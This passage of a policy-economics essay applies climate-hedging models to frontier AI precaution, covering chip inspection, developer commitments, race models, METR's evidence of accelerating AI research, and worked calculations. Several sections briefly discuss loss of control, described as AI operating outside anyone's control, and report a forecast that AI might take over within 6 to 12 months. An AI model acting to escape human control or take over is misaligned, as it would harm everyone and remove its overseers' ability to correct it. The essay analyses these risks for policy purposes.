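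If a developer secretly uses a share f of the registered chips and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of registered chips are in secret use, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In a country with a million H100s, 1 per cent is 10,000 chips, which would need almost a year to reach 10²⁶ operations at a third of full speed, so inspectors could repeat the check many times before then. This check cannot find chips that are not on the register.

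In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They warned that some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested, and that such monitoring could concentrate power among those who run it. For now, the hedge is to fund the research and trials, which governments can stop doing at any time. Until the work is finished, each side in an agreement to halt would largely have to trust the other to comply.

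After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, without giving details. The channel costs almost nothing, and either side can stop using it. It helps keep a later agreement on limits possible, because governments that have already exchanged reports on accidents will have some idea of whether to believe each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents and signed their first limits on missiles the following year.

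### Promises that depend on a warning sign

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that developers promise in advance what they will do if a model gains a dangerous ability. This prepares for limits without imposing them yet. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get such help, and delay the model if those protections were not ready. People who disagree about whether AI will become that dangerous can still accept the rule, because it places little burden on developers if the ability never appears.

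Such a conditional commitment is an act-then-learn rule in which an event rather than a date triggers the second decision. It works as a hedge only if developers prepare in advance. Promising to respond but doing nothing until the danger proves real amounts to waiting, which costs more than the hedge in the worked example. For AI, the first step includes developing tests that can detect the ability and protections that are nearly ready when it appears.

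At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A year later, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help with biological weapons, so its rule worked even though the evidence was unclear. OpenAI's 2025 framework is looser because it lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

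In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic made the strongest promise of this kind, to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not meet some of the highest security requirements without help from governments and other companies. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, publicly supported the change. The earlier policy had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without them.

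Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. Anthropic already knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The criticism is fair about the value of voluntary promises, but it does not refute the argument that a pause by one company may achieve little.

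The worked example can show how an unreliable promise harms everyone else. Suppose the danger has a one in five chance of being real. Governments take the first step, and a company promises to do the rest if the danger proves real. If the company breaks its promise, the remaining units go undone and the harm is ten times the square of the shortfall.

| Chance that the company keeps its promise | Best first step | Expected cost |
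|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 27.5 |
| 80% | 3.59 | 35.9 |
| 50% | 5.24 | 52.4 |

If there is even a one in five chance that the company will back out, governments should more than double their first step. They do worst if they trust a promise that is weaker than it looks. If they take a first step of 1.67 because they believe the promise is certain, when the true chance that the company will keep it is 50 per cent, their expected cost is 79. Anthropic's frankness therefore has some value, but it also means that governments should require more now.

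A law can make the same commitment more reliable and bind every developer at once, which would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft federal bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anyone who defends the February change by saying the whole industry needs rules should want a stronger bill.

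### How much evidence to wait for

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that scientific understanding should guide AI rules and that the rules should produce more evidence. Rules based on guesses can waste effort and fail to protect anyone. Bommasani and Singer were the lead writers of the California report on frontier AI that inspired SB 53, so this position has already influenced a law.

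In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. They noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation. Companies also hold most of the evidence about AI, so a government that waits for proof may depend on them to provide it. Casper and colleagues concluded that the first rules should require companies and researchers to look for risks and report them.

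Both groups want disclosure, testing and access for outside researchers. They differ mainly over what a government should do while the evidence is incomplete. A strict standard of proof can mean a very long wait, as in Cooke and colleagues' satellite study. But evidence of what AI can do sometimes arrives before the harm, which makes it a better trigger for government action than evidence of damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan decided to back federal legislation after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

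### Halting now, or leaving AI alone

Some people think even all of these measures together are too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for an international halt because they expect the first AI far more capable than people to kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that a campaign called Team Human wants an international agreement to slow AI down. If the next generation of models might pass a point of no return, a hedge that takes 18 months to start could come too late. This is the worst form of the hidden threshold in the climate models. Anyone who sees a substantial chance of crossing that threshold in the next year or two should want a halt now.

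For those who give it a small chance, the difficulty is that nobody can yet verify a halt abroad, so a government that halted its own companies would pay the full cost at once without knowing whether others had followed. Both groups still have reason to want chip registers, secure model weights and working inspection methods as soon as possible.

Others think that early rules do more harm than good, partly because large companies can absorb compliance costs that small ones can't. Privacy law provides some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that in the week after Europe's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, which made the market 17 per cent more concentrated, though the overall effect had faded by the end of the year. The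 state AI laws avoid much of this problem by placing their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A licence for every advanced model, as in the MONITOR Act, could be harder on new entrants.

Delay could also mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI eventually halved the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. For anyone who expects such medical progress, that is a strong argument against a long halt, but a weak one against registers and audits, which cause almost no delay. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes these deaths into account and finds that it is often best to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. Developers and governments can follow that advice only if they have kept the ability to pause.

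The fear of falling behind China is a weak objection to incident reports and outside evaluators, which would hardly slow American companies, and to better protection of weights, which would help them keep their lead. It is strongest against the pace limit in the SAFE draft, because a limit that applied only in the United States could cause American companies to lose that lead. The draft's sponsors could answer much of this objection by letting CAISI prepare the limits now but apply them only once there is a verified agreement with Beijing. The emergency power to halt a model would still be available in the meantime.

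## Which assumptions of the climate models hold for frontier AI

Most of the climate economists who recommended a modest hedge assumed that one planner chose for the whole world and would learn the truth on a known date at no cost. They also assumed that harm rose smoothly, that there was time to correct a mistake, that the first emissions cuts cost little, and that most of the harm lay decades away. None of these assumptions fits frontier AI well, and while some of the differences support a larger hedge, others support a smaller one.

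In the worked example with a one-in-five chance of danger, the best first step is 1.67 units of precaution. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The expected costs can't be used to rank the cases because the cases involve different dangers.

| Change to the worked example | Best first step | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| Only one of two developers acts now, so each early unit counts half | 0.95 | 19.0 |
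| Evidence has an even chance of coming too late, and each missing unit then costs 40 | 2.73 | 41.8 |
| Planners can take at most 6 units later | 4.00 | 23.2 |
| The later stage has half as much time | 2.86 | 28.6 |
| Each early unit gives up a benefit of 1 | 1.25 | 18.1 |

### Two developers instead of one planner

Climate modellers knew that no single planner sets the world's emissions, but they assumed one to work out what the world as a whole should do. This simplification is more misleading for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so when one country avoids emitting a tonne, the global total falls by a tonne unless emissions rise elsewhere in response. The danger from AI may instead depend mainly on the most capable model in the world. If so, a developer in second place achieves little by slowing down, and a leader's restraint helps only until a rival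 catches up.

Suppose that only one of two developers acts now and each of its units counts half. The expected cost is then

x² + 0.2(10 − x/2)²,

and the best first step is 0.95. The developer pays the full price for half the protection. If it also expects to bear only half of the later cost, it will take just 0.49. Competition is therefore a reason for a company acting alone to take a smaller step. A government that can bind both developers should still want 1.67.

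Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled the race itself. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the simplest version, where that risk is constant, the firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing only if the yearly chance of disaster exceeds

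(1 − g) × m,

where m is the yearly growth of each firm's profits when both race. If m is 10 per cent and safety research moves at half the top speed, the firms would rather race unless the chance of disaster is above 5 per cent a year. Few governments would accept a risk that high, but these firms count only their own lost profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either behaviour can persist, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its strongest model until release can build a lead before its rival responds. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report on models they use only internally.

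Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Suppose a rival is about to release a powerful AI that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. A developer that releases its own first faces the same 20 per cent chance, and otherwise wins a prize of 100. Going first is worth 80 more on average than waiting, however severe the disaster would be, because the developer faces the same risk of disaster if it waits. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow such a race. Making developers liable for the harm or sharing the prize could remove the reason to rush.

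The two models differ over whether one developer's restraint lowers the danger. In Tan's model the rival goes ahead regardless, while in Fudenberg and Koh's the rival can see the restraint and has its own reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh offer some evidence for their view, noting that when Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to pace the frontier, the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support. Voicing support commits a company to little, however, and a developer that is behind has less reason to keep its word. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and makes the gap between them a central variable, because a frontrunner can pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

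### Evidence that someone has to produce

Planners in the Stanford experiment learned the truth just after 2020, at no cost. Real climate research is slower, but anyone can measure the carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's cooperation, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI is held by the companies that build it.

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the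 research, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it remain unsure.

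The evidence also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it conceded that the true figure might well be above 2 (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Early in November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

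Outsiders learned in November about a line that Anthropic may have crossed in July. At twice the earlier pace, those four months bring about as much progress as eight months did before. Anthropic is also the developer that gave the evaluators access. Its February risk report had fared worse, since METR (2026) judged in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general problem in which the best models improve noticeably from month to month while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. The report used evidence from before December 2025 and listed a dramatic acceleration, with AI speeding up AI research, as one of several plausible futures. Nine months after publication, METR estimated that the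 acceleration had begun.

Forecasts have not filled the gap. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a model had already reached about 12 hours and called the forecast much too conservative. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's test tasks were still hard enough to tell strong models apart. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

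Suppose, then, that the evidence has an even chance of arriving too late for any further precaution, and that each missing unit then does harm worth 40. The expected cost is

x² + 0.1(10 − x)² + 0.1 × 40(10 − x),

and the best first step rises from 1.67 to 2.73. Late evidence is a reason for a larger hedge, but it is an even better reason to get the evidence sooner. Planners who kept to 1.67 would expect to pay 43.1, so the larger step saves them only 1.2. Evidence that always arrived in time would save 25. By this reckoning, a legal right for outside evaluators to enter the companies and publish what they find would be worth far more than fine-tuning the first step.

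### Harm that jumps

In DICE and most related models, harm rises smoothly with warming. Some harm from AI follows a similar pattern. Fraud, faked images and cyberattacks grow as more people use AI and as it becomes more capable, and governments can see them growing.

Loss of control could be different. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February they judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk but were improving in the relevant areas. Nobody knows how much protection against it would be enough.

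The worked example already allows for a danger of this kind. Suppose the disaster would cost 400, and the protection needed to prevent it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10 units. Each unit then lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth 40, the figure used for late evidence, so the best first step is again 2.73. If planners knew that exactly 5 units would prevent the disaster, they should take all 5 now, unless the disaster cost less than about 184, in which case they should accept the risk and take only 0.91. Knowing the threshold therefore changes the best hedge from an intermediate amount to nearly all or nothing.

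How suddenly the danger might arrive depends on whether AI's help with AI research compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how large that help must already be. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each had supplied half of past progress and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times as much labour. Cotra put the required increase in labour at four to nine times, and perhaps ten now that the easiest improvements are gone.

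Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only as moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress, though it has not yet. The possibility of a jump makes the hedge larger, but Davidson's doubts are a reason not to treat the jump as certain.

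### Time to correct a mistake

In the 1990s models, planners who got bad news in 2020 could still cut emissions as fast as they liked if they paid for it. The price rose above $1,000 a tonne in some models, but planners always had a way to respond. Planners in the worked example can also always respond, because they can take all the remaining units in the second stage.

Governments facing a dangerous AI model may not have much room to respond. According to Bengio and colleagues, major legislation typically takes years. Developers cannot recall a model once they publish its weights, and publishing them also makes it easier for users to strip out its safeguards. A small number of models support products in healthcare, finance and other industries, so fixing a fault in one of them after release disrupts everyone who relies on it.

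If planners must be able to reach 10 units and can take at most 6 later, they have to take 4 in the first step. This holds even if the danger is very unlikely, which is the weakness of any target that planners must meet no matter what. If they may fall short, the size of the first step depends on how much harm the shortfall causes. It is still 4 units if each missing unit causes harm of 40, but only 2 if each causes harm of 20.

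In some respects AI is easier to correct than the climate. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But some of the danger accumulates. Pausing development leaves existing AI models just as capable, and in Fudenberg and Koh's economic model they remain a risk until safety research catches up. If capability is ahead of safety by a year of full-speed development, and safety research moves at half that speed during the pause, catching up takes two years.

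METR's estimate affects this assumption most directly. If AI advances twice as fast, the later stage is half as long. If costs rise with the square of the pace, the same work costs twice as much, and the best first step rises from 1.67 to 2.86. Every value in METR's range gives a hedge larger than 1.67.

| Speed of AI progress compared with the earlier pace | Best first step |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.80 |
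| 1.4 times | 2.19 |
| 2 times | 2.86 |
| 2.9 times | 3.67 |

But faster AI could also make later precautions cheaper, because AI can write tests, find security flaws and monitor other models. If it halved the cost of every later unit, the two effects would cancel and the best first step would return to 1.67. Such a reduction is plausible for technical work but much less so for legislation, training auditors or an agreement with China, so the case for starting early is strongest for those measures.

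### Early precaution and early benefits

Incident reports, chip registers and outside audits resemble the first tonnes of abatement in DICE, which cost almost nothing. Slowing AI development is different because of a benefit that climate models do not need to include.

A country that replaces coal power to cut emissions still gets electricity, but a country that slows AI has to wait longer for the product. Bengio and colleagues point to uses in healthcare, scientific research and education, and report at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. Stronger models may also help to solve the safety problems that the pause is meant to address, whereas burning more coal does little to improve solar panels.

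If each early unit of precaution means giving up a benefit of 1, the best first step falls from 1.67 to 1.25. If it means giving up 4, the best first step is zero, and planners should wait. Large early benefits are therefore a good reason for a smaller hedge, at least when the hedge is to slow down.

Other precautions, such as better protection of model weights or more truthful assistants, also benefit the company that takes them. If each early unit adds a benefit of 1, the best first step rises to 2.08. The size of an AI hedge depends a good deal on which precautions make up the units, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same however a country avoids it.

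### Harm within years

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, Yohe's 25 years between decisions cut the first step in the worked example to 0.87. With only two years between decisions, the first step is 1.59. AI might also make people richer so quickly that planners should use a higher discount rate. If consumption grew by 10 per cent a year and planners added this to the 3 per cent, the first step with a two-year gap would be 1.35, still well above 0.87.

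Some forecasters now expect the danger to arrive sooner than that. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until developers had better alignment and security. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI far more capable than people by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports many sceptics, whose doubts are reasonable because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far this carries over to more complicated work.

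The sceptics' view should reduce the hedge, but not by much. If the second stage is ten years away, the best first step at 3 per cent is 1.30. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

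### Objections that survive

The most serious objection is that nobody can say what a unit of AI precaution is. Climate modellers disagree about how much warming a tonne of emissions causes and how much harm that warming does, but they agree that emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases, which raises the temperature. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about its structure, and from deep uncertainty. Climate research has all three, but for AI the structure is the larger problem, because no agreed equation connects an audit or a month of safety research to a lower chance of disaster. The worked example can therefore show whether a difference raises or lowers the hedge, but the figure 2.73 does not measure an actual quantity.

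Precautions might also fail. If they had an even chance of working, the effective cost of a missing unit when the evidence comes late would be 20 instead of 40, and the first step would fall from 2.73 to 1.82. That is still above 1.67, but the argument for a larger hedge would be much weaker. Climate policy has no close equivalent, because a tonne of carbon left in the ground certainly doesn't warm the planet.

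Rivalry is also still an objection, but only for those who have to act alone. Suppose evidence has an even chance of coming too late and each early unit gives up a benefit of 1. A government that can bind both developers should then take a first step of 2.27, while a single company whose units count for half as much should take 0.98. Both figures follow from the same beliefs about the danger, so a company that does less than its government should require is not necessarily careless or dishonest about the risk.
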